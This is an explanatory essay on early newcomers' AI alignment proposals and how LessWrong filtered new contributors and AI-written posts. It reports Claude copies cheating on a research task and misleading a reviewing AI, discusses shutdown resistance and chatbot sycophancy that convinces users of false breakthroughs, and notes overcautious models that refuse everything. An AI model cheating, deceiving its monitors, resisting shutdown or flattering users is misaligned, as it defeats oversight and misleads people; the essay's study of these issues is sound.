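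Claude's proposals were very repetitive. For flattery, 98 percent used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-flattering answers. But across the ten faults, a wider range of ideas was not associated with better scores, which is somewhat at odds with the April result. Known techniques may have been good enough for these faults, in which case refining one is a better use of time than looking for another.

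The experienced humans weren't obviously more original. An AI judge scored the novelty of their ideas at 36 out of 100 on flattery and 41 on power-seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for Claude's ordinary winning methods. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only five human ideas and one AI's opinion, but it doesn't support the belief that a few years in the field stops people from suggesting familiar ideas.

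Anthropic wants to automate work on well-defined problems so that people can spend their time on the vaguer and riskier ones that need human judgement. It has also tried the method on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65 percent of the gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72 percent. These scores cover only the ten faults that the researchers chose to measure, and another version of the report has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

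Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on such problems will carry over to those where human judgement is unreliable. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also worry about combining evidence. If an AI writes ten papers that each suggest its successor is safe, a reader may feel very reassured, but all ten could depend on one mistaken assumption. This is more likely than with ten human authors because copies of a model share their training.

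In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith takes some comfort that other fields also have difficulty checking an AI's work. He expects companies to put a lot of effort into solving this problem because it blocks so much profitable automation. But he adds that the solutions may come too late for alignment, and that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment.

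The newcomers' favourite idea became a serious research programme. They deserve little credit for this, since Leike was already writing about the approach in 2022 and the companies had little need for people on a forum to suggest it. The remaining work was engineering and checking, and posts that proposed the idea in general terms helped with neither.

### Build an AI that does nothing

Newcomers repeatedly proposed building an AI that never acts and so can't hurt anyone. Raemon called this "a very expensive rock", because it wouldn't stop other people from building AIs that do act.

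The idea behind it is sensible, since a system with fewer abilities has fewer ways to cause harm. Some researchers would restrict a powerful AI to answering questions or making predictions for this reason. Doing so trades usefulness for safety, and a designer who gives up all of the usefulness is left with the rock.

Alignment researchers now have to guard against accidentally making models that are safe only because they are useless. A chatbot that refuses every request will never tell a lie or help a criminal, so it would do very well on many safety tests. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, however safe it seemed. For the larger models, they also rejected methods that made them refuse harmless requests more often.

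### Give it a good goal in plain English

Raemon objected that nobody knew how to point an AI at such a goal, but mentioned one dissenter, the alignment researcher Mark Xu. Xu agreed that nobody could yet get an AI to do moderately complicated things, but thought existing training methods would probably lead to AIs that could. Xu was proved right fairly soon, and companies now train their models using long documents in English about how the models should behave.

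But a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. In the August study, the copies of Claude worked under written rules, one of which banned them from using the test questions in any form. A second AI read their code to enforce the rules. Out of 1,601 attempts, the researchers caught 39 that involved cheating. Most of these resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight of them Claude tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. In one case it planned to copy the pattern of a flattery test and prepared an excuse, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern", which shows that it understood the rule.

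This is a low rate of cheating, and none of the cheats became a winning method, but they make the 2023 objection look slightly misdirected. The first problem Raemon expected was that an AI wouldn't be able to do what the sentence asked, and the system that cheated was able to do it.

### Switch it off

Newcomers often proposed unplugging an AI if it misbehaves. The usual objection is that being switched off would hinder almost any goal an AI might have, so a capable AI has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. Its owners would also have to notice the problem in time.

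This proposal has led to the most interesting theory. The 2023 contest, which drew 118 entries and awarded seven main prizes, included a category for the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000. He proved two theorems that together imply, roughly, that under certain conditions a more useful agent will try to interfere with the button in more situations.

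Thornley then looked for a condition that a designer could safely drop, and chose the requirement that an agent can always rank its options or count them as exactly equal. A person who is exactly indifferent between two holidays will take whichever comes with an extra dollar. But someone choosing between two very different careers may have no preference, even after one salary goes up by a dollar. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this second way between being switched off earlier and later, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to change the time. He suggested training this by repeatedly putting an agent in the same situation and rewarding it for choosing evenly between the options, though he called the method speculative.

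Another winner, Maximilian Snyder, proved that no agent can meet both of two desirable conditions without having circular preferences. The first is that when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one that serves its goal better. The second is that it never gives up anything to change the chance of shutdown. Anyone with a new proposal can use the proof to check which condition theirs breaks. Ryan Carey, commenting on the contest results, doubted that the usual definition of an AI that accepts correction was exactly what a safety guarantee needs, and pointed to a different definition in one of his own papers.

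"Just unplug it" still isn't a good post. Thornley's work is useful because it starts from the standard objection and examines exactly which assumptions produce it, whereas most of the people Raemon was turning away hadn't heard of the objection.

### What was bad about the bad ideas

Many of the 31 comments on Wentworth's essay are about whether "bad" was the right word. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who later joined Anthropic, didn't think the proposals to use AI were crazy or bad. He thought they were reasonable directions, though nobody knew how to make them work yet. He would tell a newcomer that they were "entire research topics unto themselves" and not yet ideas for solving alignment. Nicholas Kross, who had done one of Wentworth's exercises with someone at a conference, came away with the same lesson about his own proposals.

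In the most popular comment, a user called moridinamael raised a different worry, that people might be rejecting ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only those that are guaranteed to fail. Perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work, moridinamael suggested, and the field will end up with many half-developed ideas that everybody abandoned at the first objection.

Wentworth thought this confused a guarantee with robustness. Something unexpected always happens in a new field, so a plan that breaks at the first surprise will fail. Newcomers often answer an objection by saying that the particular failure is unlikely, but he thought they should ask what else would break the plan in the same way.

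Four years later, Hubinger's description fits human feedback and AI assistance better than Wentworth's does. Both approaches were incomplete, but people who worked on them got results. Wentworth could fairly reply that those results come from models whose mistakes people can still mostly find, and that his objection was always about later models. In 2024 he made a related complaint about professional researchers. As their proposers put them, the rock proposal was wrong because it ignored other developers, and the plug proposal was wrong because it ignored the machine's incentives. The proposal to state the goal in English was partly right.

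To a LessWrong reader in 2023, the twentieth post suggesting AI assistants for alignment research was as tiresome as the twentieth suggesting pulling the plug, even though the first idea had a future. Moderators could be right to reject a post even if they misjudged its idea. The repeated posts are good evidence that newcomers diluted the pool of submissions, but much weaker evidence that they had poor instincts about what would matter.

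### The opposite mistake

Radford Neal, commenting on Wentworth's essay, raised the concern that a newcomer who learns all the standard objections may end up thinking like everyone else. Perhaps the field needs a new idea less than it needs someone who can see that an accepted objection to an old one is mistaken. He thought a beginner was less likely to notice such a mistake after hearing a respected mentor dismiss the idea in person than after reading the same dismissal in a paper. Wentworth said that for this reason he gave his own students little direct feedback and preferred them to look for flaws in each other's plans. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, suspected that the field had already suffered from too many people learning to imitate Yudkowsky's way of thinking.

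Later that month, Akash and Thomas Larsen published a list of common mistakes, which appears on the EA Forum as *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022). They warned new researchers against:

1. believing that they must catch up on the literature before they contribute ideas;
2. pursuing stand-in goals, such as general skill in machine learning, and forgetting what these are for;
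3. assuming that they are stupid when they don't understand something, when the writer may have been unclear or wrong;
4. rarely challenging the ideas and frames of authority figures;
5. treating a disagreement as a clash of intuitions and leaving it there, without turning the intuitions into hypotheses;
6. joining a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help to solve alignment;
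7. spending years on background mathematics or a degree.

At least three of these are about deferring too much. The example given for the fourth is the common division of alignment into an "inner" and an "outer" problem. A newcomer hears that the inner problem is the important one and starts working on it, without realising that the division is only one way of describing the situation. This also produces correlated bets, which are harder to spot than the ones Wentworth complained about because work within an accepted frame looks competent.

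Their advice also conflicts with what LessWrong's moderators wanted. Akash and Larsen encouraged people to write down naive hypotheses before reading all the literature, because other people's frames are harder to ignore afterward. Raemon told people whose posts on AI had fallen short to read for about 16 hours and think about one open question for about four before posting again. A newcomer could follow both by keeping the early hypotheses in a notebook or trying them on friends. Posting them straight to LessWrong in April 2023 would have given Raemon more posts to review.

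The two essays from September 2022 also disagree about how long newcomers need. Akash and Larsen thought a person could get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year, while Wentworth thought useful work took about five years. These estimates measure different things, and neither was based on data. One reader of the "7 traps" essay asked how its authors knew their advice would produce a productive field rather than more people like the existing researchers, who hadn't solved alignment.

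Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who was new to the subject himself, pointed out that such advice tends to assume a reader in their early twenties with no expertise. He wrote that people who arrive from an established career are less likely to defer, but may decide, as he admitted he sometimes had, that alignment would go much faster if everyone understood their old field. A group of such people would have many bad ideas, but they would be different ones.

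## How LessWrong filtered new contributors

Before April 2023, LessWrong's moderators published almost anything a newcomer wrote in earnest. Ruby described their standard on a scale from 0, for spam, to 7, for the work of the very top researchers. They accepted posts from level 2 up, which meant that the writing was good enough or at least sincere. When moderators thought a post was bad, they usually approved it and then downvoted it.

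When newcomers rushed in, Ruby considered moving the minimum standard to somewhere between level 3, for posts that don't seem very wrong or confused, and level 5, for posts that seem novel and interesting. For the time being, Ruby expected to require a level between 2.5 and 4. Even at level 4, which rules out beginners' questions, newcomers would need to be clear and know the basics but wouldn't have to be original.

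### What changed in spring 2023

In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, Raemon announced two changes that would take effect within about a day. New users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and users would need a minimum karma, probably between 1 and 10, to vote.

The team did start screening comments. After a couple of weeks it was rejecting about nine comments and a few posts a day, while two or three comments a day from newish users met the standard. It is less clear what happened to the voting threshold. Ruby didn't mention a minimum when explaining the voting system to newcomers that May.

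Raemon compared a first post to a university application. Moderators had many first posts to read, so they wanted newcomers to state their main point and intended readers in about three sentences at the top. Raemon advised against starting with fiction or a long manifesto because moderators couldn't judge either quickly.

LessWrong held posts about AI to a higher standard because there were so many of them. People whose posts fell short got Raemon's advice to read for about 16 hours and think for about 4 before trying again. Raemon expected this to produce something from which a moderator could tell whether the person should carry on, but didn't claim that 20 hours would make anyone a good fit for alignment research. Raemon was also happy for the advice to put off people who had confused ideas and didn't want to work on them. Twenty hours is a lot to ask of a busy expert in another field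 who has one useful objection, though not of someone who wants a career in alignment.

People who weren't ready for this could use open threads. LessWrong had a monthly thread for general questions and frequent ones for questions about AI. Ruby had thought for a while about rejecting introductory AI material, but didn't like turning away people who came for it. In a thread, established users could answer beginners if they wanted to, and everyone else could skip the thread.

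Some users wanted a larger separate area. One described Sons of Sam Horn, a baseball forum that let anyone post in a loosely moderated "Sandbox" and invited people who did well there to become full members. Ruby was reluctant, and thought LessWrong's earlier split into two sections, Main and Discussion, had worked badly. Even a permissive section needs some filtering, because people will stop reading it and writing for it if it gets bad enough.

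In May, Ruby published *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023), which the site sends to new users. It covers the site's culture, recommended reading and how to get a first post accepted. It also lists how moderators respond to people who make the site worse, ranging from warnings and rate limits to temporary and full bans. Ruby acknowledged that the people who most need such a guide will probably ignore it, and that it will most worry those who need it least.

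Raemon had the same worry about a notice that newcomers see when they start writing a first post. The notice might make the most scrupulous readers put off posting for too long, and they may also be the most likely to write something decent. After a week, it hadn't obviously reduced the number of people who submitted posts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the number could stay the same even if careless writers replaced careful ones.

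The team also wanted outsiders to be able to check its decisions. Raemon abandoned a five-minute attempt at a public list of rejected posts in April, but the team had a page running by early May. Ruby's *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) describes the page, which shows rejected submissions, usually with a reason and without the author's name. Ruby invited readers to look for good submissions that moderators had wrongly rejected, and to complain by private message, in an open thread or in a post of their own.

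### Why the right threshold depends on volume

Moderators will reject some good posts and accept some bad ones. Ruby argued that at a given level of skill, they can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. How strict they should be therefore depends on how much bad material comes in.

Suppose moderators accept 90 percent of good posts and 20 percent of bad ones. This works well when the site gets five of each per day. If bad posts rise to 45 a day, two-thirds of what the moderators publish will be bad, even though their judgement hasn't changed. They can respond with a stricter rule that accepts 60 percent of good posts and 3 percent of bad ones.

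| Submitted per day | Rule | Good posts accepted | Bad posts accepted | Share of accepted posts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 good, 5 bad | Lenient | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |
| 5 good, 45 bad | Lenient | 4.5 | 9 | 33% |
| 5 good, 45 bad | Strict | 3 | 1.35 | 69% |

The strict rule undoes most of the damage, but it rejects 40 percent of good posts instead of 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that both rules require about the same skill from moderators. The rules can be modeled as different cutoffs on the same two bell curves, one for moderators' impressions of good posts and one for bad posts, with equal widths and means about 2.1 standard deviations apart. Moderators would have to reject more than half of the good posts to get back to 82 percent.

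So a site can reasonably become stricter even when its moderators know they will turn good people away. But the example treats all good posts as equally good. If a field gets most of its benefit from a few outstanding ideas, losing two good posts in five could outweigh the benefit of stricter moderation, especially if moderators find an unusual idea harder to recognise than a competent one. The example also leaves out posts by established users, which dilute the bad ones. Ruby was most worried about the ratio of newcomers to existing members, and thought the site could absorb beginners as long as they remained a modest share.

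### Rate limits tied to votes

Rate limits cap how often someone may post or comment. The team had begun imposing them by hand some months before the April announcement, as a milder alternative to temporary bans. Raemon then proposed making them the default, with everyone starting at one comment a day and one post a week. The comment limit would rise to about three a day after the first upvote and disappear at around 5 to 10 karma, but it would return for anyone whose contributions stopped earning upvotes.

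The proposal covered people who had written nothing terrible because Raemon thought that even harmless comments use up attention. Raemon estimated that this attention was worth perhaps a fifth of a karma point per comment. On this estimate, 100 comments that earn 10 points in total use up 20 points' worth of attention, so their author has made the site slightly worse even if nobody downvoted them.

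In the meantime, moderators were restricting users by hand and in a hurry. The team was spending a couple of person-hours a day on moderation while also building the tools for it. A user called amelia received a largely templated message about a restriction on her account. When she wrote about it publicly, Raemon read her posts in more depth, found her comments mostly fine and lifted the restriction.

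The automatic system came in June 2023, by which time the April rush had died down. Raemon expected more bursts like it and wanted to be ready. In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023), Raemon set out a gentler version of the April proposal, in which most of the stronger limits require downvotes from several people. These were the main limits on comments as of January 2025, with the default limits on posts:

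| Who it applies to | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Last 20 posts and comments total 1 point or lower, for users with less than 2,000 karma | 3 comments a day |
| Last 20 total −1 or lower, with at least 3 downvoters | 1 comment an hour |
| Last 20 total −5 or lower, with at least 4 downvoters | 1 comment a day |
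| Last 20 total −15 or lower, with at least 4 downvoters and total karma of 500 or less | 1 comment every 3 days |
| Last month's share of those 20 totals −30 or lower, with at least 5 downvoters and total karma of −1 or lower | 1 comment a week |

Raemon later added that the escalating limits apply only to users with negative total karma, although several entries on the list don't include that condition. Most of the limits based on recent scores don't restrict comments on people's own posts. Raemon expected to catch some newcomers who had posted in good faith, and compared this to landing in a spam filter.

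Established users soon found problems with the limits. One, bhauth, advised others trying to avoid them to strong-downvote a dumb comment on their post instead of replying and, if limited, to write comments nobody would vote on until the unpopular ones dropped out of their last 20. Raemon thought the system probably shouldn't have limited bhauth, and agreed that the minimum number of downvoters wasn't working well. Frequent commenters will collect a few downvoters even if most readers like what they write, and after that one strong downvote can get them limited.

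A single user can trigger the limit in the third row. If a newcomer's last 20 comments have earned 15 points in total, two strong downvotes from one user with 10,000 karma take away 18, leaving −3. In the comments on *"Rate limiting" as a mod tool*, an earlier post by Raemon, a user worried that someone could seek out people with low recent scores and silence them this way. Another participant expected that other readers would often vote the comments back up. One rate-limited user reported that people had tried to help by upvoting comments going back years, and Raemon warned that this might count as voter fraud.

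The system was still running in 2026. Around the start of the year, a user who had written a few comments at quiet times of night was limited to three comments a day under the rule in the third row, because the account's last 20 contributions had earned less than 2 points in total. *New User's Guide to LessWrong* still told newcomers in 2026 that moderators assess every first post and comment and hold AI material to a particularly high standard. The EA Forum adopted LessWrong's automatic limits in August 2025, after its moderators noticed more new users posting low-quality text written by AI. Submissions to LessWrong were also growing fast that year, so by Ruby's argument there was little reason to relax the filtering.

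### Vladimir Nesov and the risk of negative selection

Raemon expected Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing user, to object that the limits were negative selection, meaning that they excluded people for a visible fault and could also exclude unusual, very able people. A writer who takes risks will post some bad comments along with the good ones. Raemon accepted that the limits might punish such writers, but thought the number of mediocre comments was already doing harm and didn't know what else to do.

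Nesov replied that the team should test the proposed limits on the first comments of users in good standing who had started commenting in the previous three or four years. If the limits would almost never have blocked those comments, the team could go ahead. If no version passed, he thought introducing limits would be "very bad". In that case, he suggested that new users start with almost no limit and that users with high karma be able to vote to restrict particular people.

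Raemon said that he spent about a month before the launch looking at how the proposed measures applied to LessWrong's current users. The team's experience of reading about 20 posts and comments a day from fairly new users also helped him choose the thresholds. This check shows which current users the limits would affect, but not whether today's best contributors would have got past them as beginners, which is what Nesov wanted to know.

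His test could count the blocked comments, but it would also have missed anyone who didn't come back after being unable to answer a question until the next day. The people in the test had joined before the 2023 rush and may not have resembled those who joined during it.

The vote-based limits add up the scores of 20 contributions, so an erratic writer can make up for many bad comments with one that earns 50 points. A newcomer's first submission has no other scores to offset it, and a single moderator decides on it quickly, so the risk of negative selection is probably greater at the initial review.

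### Complaints of gatekeeping

An academic who posted as Portia found the April announcement funny. LessWrong's members complained that universities and companies ignored them for lacking degrees and peer-reviewed papers, Portia wrote, and now they were going to ignore newcomers for not having read LessWrong. Portia argued that many of these newcomers would know things the members didn't. LessWrong's essential reading was also harder to learn than an academic subject, according to Portia, because it was extremely long, scattered and often out of date. Portia added that explaining an idea to outsiders is a good way to find its weak points.

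A moderator answered that this depends on how many newcomers there are. A large community can explain things to a few of them, but LessWrong couldn't let half its posts ignore everything its members had already worked out. The moderator added that academic journals also work only because editors reject submissions. Another user said they didn't care about academic recognition at all. Portia later apologised for the tone, but still found it jarring to belong to both groups and see each call the other elitist for doing the same thing.

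The reply addresses the number of newcomers better than their knowledge. A physicist and a teenager who have both just read the TIME article may make the same beginner's mistake about AI, and a moderator who rejects posts for that mistake will reject both. In its draft explanation for rejected users, the team does say that the best way to disagree is to show why people hold the common view and then criticise those reasons, which an expert can do, but only after learning that view.

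Existing members disagreed about how high to set the bar for newcomers. One wanted them to know 80 to 100 percent of the Sequences, and expected to comment more often if fewer discussions only went over the basics. Another pointed out that most posts received hardly any comments, and feared that a higher bar would reduce discussion even further.

Some newcomers wanted the moderators to be stricter. One whose first posts had drawn downvotes and criticism told Ruby that a clear rejection would have been much better, ideally with some friendly advice and no further punishment. Ruby defended the new system on similar grounds, arguing that quick feedback from one moderator hurts less than downvotes from a crowd, so newcomers should feel freer to submit things.

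This works only if the feedback is useful. In August 2023 a newcomer complained on the EA Forum about trying to publish a proposed measure of AI alignment on LessWrong. By the newcomer's account, the moderators found the first version too simple and the longer one too complex, then declined to read further versions closely enough to decide. The newcomer tried the open thread instead and was banned. An EA Forum reader found the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow, so the moderators may well have been right about it. But the newcomer came away believing that LessWrong didn't want diverse opinions, and had little idea what a better post would look like.

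### The 2024 dispute over limits and bans

On 4 April 2024, the user Gerald Monroe noticed that moderators had limited a group of users, including him, for what looked like three weeks each. In *What’s with all the bans recently* (2024), he went through their records and tried to work out the reason for each of these limits, which he called soft bans. He wrote that many of the users had positive karma and almost all were trying to contribute, but the moderators hadn't warned them or pointed to particular comments. Monroe had expected to find that LessWrong was punishing people who weren't worried enough about AI, but he dropped that explanation after finding plenty of worried people on the list too.

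The moderator kave said the team was trying out a new rule that flagged users who had received roughly five downvotes from people with more than 1,000 karma, on comments that already had negative scores. Kave and Habryka, who heads LessWrong, reviewed each case by hand and imposed a limit on 60 percent of those flagged. Kave didn't think the rule had "an amazing track record so far". Because the moderators set these limits by hand, the users probably saw no explanation when they tried to comment, and kave conceded that the team perhaps should have provided one.

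Habryka defended the limits on everyone on Monroe's list. He judged people by their effect on the site's discussions and gave no credit for effort. He thought the team owed explanations to established users but mostly not to new ones, and said it hadn't given the established users in this batch enough chance to argue back. After spending many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback, he had concluded that it rarely helped much, particularly the second or third time. The exceptions were teenagers and people still learning English, who often improved a lot.

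Monroe also wanted written rules. Habryka answered that people would push up against any clear line, so LessWrong had something more like case law. To guard against bias, he said, he tried to hold himself to a higher standard before limiting someone who disagreed with him. But he was comfortable judging how people reasoned, and thought someone who argued from authority or disliked talking in probabilities probably belonged elsewhere.

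The two sides also disagreed about whether Monroe had received a warning. Habryka produced messages from April 2023 in which moderators told Monroe that most people didn't seem to find his comments helpful enough. They said he had earned nearly 1,000 karma from nearly 900 comments, which they considered a poor average, and that his limit at the time was his warning. Monroe found the warning astonishingly vague and objected that the punishment had come first. Another user, who had asked for evidence, read the messages and sided with Habryka.

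Others on the list reacted very differently. One blamed a bad April Fools' joke, apologised and didn't contest the limit. Another admitted that his ideas might look like "word salad" to 90 percent of users, but expected the other 10 percent to find value in them. Cases like his are hard for any filter because a misunderstood original thinker could write the same thing as a confused person.

The dispute suggests that the filter was hard to understand from outside. It is only weak evidence that LessWrong was suppressing particular opinions about AI, since the chief critic looked for that pattern and didn't find it. Some of the limited users had contributed for years, so the team was now using tools it had built for a rush of newcomers to manage everybody.

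### What the rejected posts can show

Anyone can read the submissions that LessWrong rejected. One reader who looked soon after the page opened said that it hurt to look at and that they respected the moderators more afterwards. The page included an article in Chinese, a video message addressed to Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night. The reader was more sympathetic to the fiction and the beginners' questions, which they thought would have been fine once a month but not every day.

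The moderators' standard reasons for rejection include low-quality or introductory AI content, failure to address earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and a missing or unclear introduction. These reasons match the complaints about repeated proposals. The page therefore supports the claim that a lot of weak AI writing was arriving in 2023, and readers can check this themselves without trusting the moderators' descriptions.

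The record of rejected posts can't show that submissions had got worse. Until that spring, moderators had approved many posts of the kind they now rejected, so there is no comparable set of earlier rejections. AI posts faced a higher standard than others, which inflates their share of the rejections. The team handles ordinary spam separately, so the record leaves out the worst submissions.

The number of rejections also doesn't show what fraction of submissions was good. In April 2023 the team rejected about nine comments a day and accepted two or three, or roughly one in five. If it was using the lenient rule from the example above, only about 2 percent of the comments were good, compared with about a third if it was using the strict one. A reader could narrow this range by grading a random sample of rejected and accepted comments without knowing which were which. Skimming them would be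 less reliable, because readers mostly notice the memorably bad ones.

Good contributors who gave up are even harder to trace. People who leave after reading the notice about high standards never submit anything. Someone who takes a rejected post to another site appears on the page once, without a name, and outsiders can't find out what that person did next. In the 2024 discussion, one user said they had stopped participating after being rate-limited the year before, and that better conversations were happening elsewhere. Their departure may have been a loss to LessWrong, or the rate limit may have worked as intended.

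Weak moderation also drives people away, and they don't appear in the records either. Raemon thought having a lot of cranks around puts off people who do real work. When a user asked in 2024 whether the rate limits had improved anything measurable, the moderators had no written results. Habryka's impression was that the effect had been fairly small, mostly because the limits were generous. The team wanted to know whether people who write good posts enjoyed the site more than before, but too much else had changed to tell. The team could learn more about the newcomers by accepting a random sample of borderline first posts and following what their authors wrote over the next year.

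## AI-written submissions and the rules against them

By mid-2025, LessWrong's moderators were rejecting a new kind of first post. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts in which they said they had discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A chatbot also appeared to have written most of these posts. The evidence usually came from prompting the chatbot to act as an AI that was waking up. Raemon wanted someone to write a standard reply that could talk these users out of their belief.

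The newcomers of 2023 had mostly repeated ideas that are easy to think of. Many in this new group used AI chatbots that agreed with them and could turn a vague idea into something that looked like a research paper.

### How a chatbot can convince someone of a breakthrough

Training on human feedback tends to make chatbots agreeable. They are also very good at inferring from a few words what sort of conversation a user wants, so a user who asks leading questions will usually get the answers those questions suggest.

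Suppose someone with no training in physics suspects that memory and gravity obey the same law, and asks a chatbot whether this could be true. The chatbot calls it an intriguing connection and offers to express it mathematically. The resulting equations look like the ones in published papers, but the person can't tell whether they mean anything. Because the chatbot produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, the next reply treats the theory as established and adds to it. If the person asks whether they are fooling themselves, the chatbot may answer that such scepticism shows how sound the work is. After fifty exchanges, the person has a long document, a set of technical terms and the feeling that an expert colleague has checked every step.

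Praise from a source that praises nearly everything is weak evidence that a theory is right. Suppose 1 in 100 amateur theories is right, and a chatbot approves of 99 percent of the right ones and 95 percent of the wrong ones. Its approval raises the chance that a theory is right from 1 percent to about 1.04 percent. More praise in the same conversation adds even less, because it mostly repeats the earlier judgment. Approval from a reviewer who accepts 80 percent of right theories and 5 percent of wrong ones would raise the chance much more, to about 14 percent, though the theory would still probably be wrong.

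The 2025 essay "So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT" answered Raemon's request. It was for people who believed a chatbot had become conscious while talking to them, and it tried to explain what had happened without mocking them.

### What the moderators counted

A user called Stephen suspected that chatbots were telling these people to post on LessWrong, and spent 20 minutes testing several chatbots. Every one included LessWrong among its suggestions, and ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum. Stephen had previously mentioned LessWrong on some of the accounts used, so those results are weaker evidence, but the free chatbots in private browser windows gave similar answers.

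The first estimate was also too high. Raemon followed it with a table by RobertM, another moderator, which put the average for the previous month at about 8 a day, up from below 1 and clearly rising. The table left out comments, which added another 80 that month. The figure of 8 confused Raemon, because the team was processing about 30 new users each morning and rejecting probably more than three-quarters of them for AI writing. He thought he might be lumping several groups together, or that the queue built up whenever the team put off this annoying job. Eight months later he remembered the number as 15 to 20 a day. RobertM's figure is the best of these because it came from a count. Even 8 a day is a lot, given that the team rejected only a few posts a day for all reasons during the rush of April 2023.

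None of these numbers measures how common the problem is among newcomers to alignment. They count people who submitted something to one website, and chatbots were sending people with this experience there. One commenter reasoned that if LessWrong alone received this many, the effect of chatbots on people's thinking must be terrible. Stephen's check is a partial answer, because LessWrong was collecting cases from everywhere. But the count leaves out people who kept their discovery to themselves, as well as newcomers who joined a training programme or read for a year without posting. Some of the people rejected for AI writing had no grand theory and had only used a chatbot to do the writing.

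The submissions also changed quickly. By early 2026, Raemon was seeing far fewer submissions about awakenings and more reports of machine-learning experiments. A typical author had worked with ChatGPT for months, removing parts of a small model or altering its internal signals to see what happened. Many said they weren't experts but had made a good-faith effort to check the work. The posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should interest anyone. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

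Later that year, two new users in one week reported that Claude had told them it urgently needed to talk to its creators. Raemon was fairly confident this was another kind of role-play. But these users seemed worried and seemed to be trying to do the right thing, and he felt worse about simply telling them not to post AI text. He also thought some future AI might really be trying to pass on such a message, and that the change from role-play to real messages could be gradual.

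### Signs of a false breakthrough, and a way to check

eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, wrote for people whose discovery was a scientific theory and not a conscious chatbot. The essay says that some of these things will probably be true of anyone who has fallen into the trap:

- A chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory of the user switched on.
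- The chatbot helped to develop the idea, and perhaps wrote code or put it into mathematical form.
- The subject is physics, mathematics, AI, computer science, cryptography or consciousness, and often a mixture of these.
- The person has never published peer-reviewed research in the area.
- The write-up is full of words like "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence", or of newly invented terms.
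- The chatbot has talked about how brilliant the person is, or assured them that they aren't crazy.

The list describes people who get fooled, but an outsider who was right could also match most of it, so eggsyntax also suggested three checks.

The first takes a few minutes. The person describes the work to a leading model that has never discussed it, ideally from a new account, and asks how valid and novel it is and whether the mathematics is correct. They shouldn't say the work is theirs, and they should decide before reading the answer how much weight to give it. If the answer is critical, they will want to show it to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.

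Next, the person states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly registers what it predicts, and runs an experiment that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false. If the work passes this test, the third step is to write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the data and the critical review, and politely ask for comments. Even then, eggsyntax thought the theory had a good chance of being wrong, as most new scientific ideas are.

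Charlie Steiner objected to the second step, arguing that plenty of real science involves no new experiment, such as building equipment or finding a simpler explanation of existing results. He would ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The essay's author agreed with most of this but feared that readers who had been fooled would decide they were exceptions. Steiner describes science more accurately, but the stricter rule may well be better advice for someone who has been told for three months that they are a genius.

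### LessWrong's rules of 2025 and 2026

LessWrong had already adopted a policy on AI writing in March 2025, because more and more submissions seemed at least partly written by a language model. Authors could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. Raw AI text could go in a labelled section that readers had to click to open. First-time writers couldn't use AI text at all, according to a note at the top of the policy.

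The policy also addressed AI agents directly. They needed a human co-author in nearly all cases, but an agent with little-known information that would substantially improve humanity's prospects could post it alone.

Before 2022, a person who submitted 2,000 words had at least spent the time to write them, which deterred some people with nothing to say. Chatbots removed that deterrent, and the minute-per-50-words rule tried to restore it. But moderators couldn't see how long anyone had spent, so in practice they judged submissions by their style. The team later admitted that this had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which it enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

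In March 2026, LessWrong replaced these rules and released a new editor with labelled blocks for AI text. Claude wrote part of the announcement, in one of the blocks. The new rules depend on who produced the wording:

| Must go in a labelled block | Can appear as ordinary text |
|---|---|
| Text that an AI wrote | Text that a person wrote and an AI lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and an AI substantially revised | A person's own account of facts or arguments found with AI help |
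| Text that an AI wrote and a person revised | Computer code |

The team judged what counted as "substantially" case by case, without a fixed definition. Habryka drew the line somewhere between changing scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

A detector now scores posts by established users as well as new ones, and the site automatically rejects any post that scores above a set threshold. The team also lowered that threshold. It didn't relax its standards for newcomers, and it warned that a first post made up mostly of labelled blocks would probably fail.

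LessWrong's standard rejection notice includes a category for text that is "not obviously not Language Model", which puts the burden of proof on the author. The notice says the team gets lots of AI essays and papers every day and can't review them all thoroughly. It recommends submitting a short piece built around the author's strongest argument, which is close to what Raemon asked of newcomers in 2023.

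### The argument from testimony

The 2026 rules draw on an argument in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) that readers can get different things from identical texts published by two people. People who make a claim stake some of their reputation on it, and readers remember whom to trust on subjects such as mathematics or dealing with emotions. Readers can also ask an author what they meant, what else they considered and what they are still unsure about, but there may be nobody who can answer if the author copied the claim from a chatbot.

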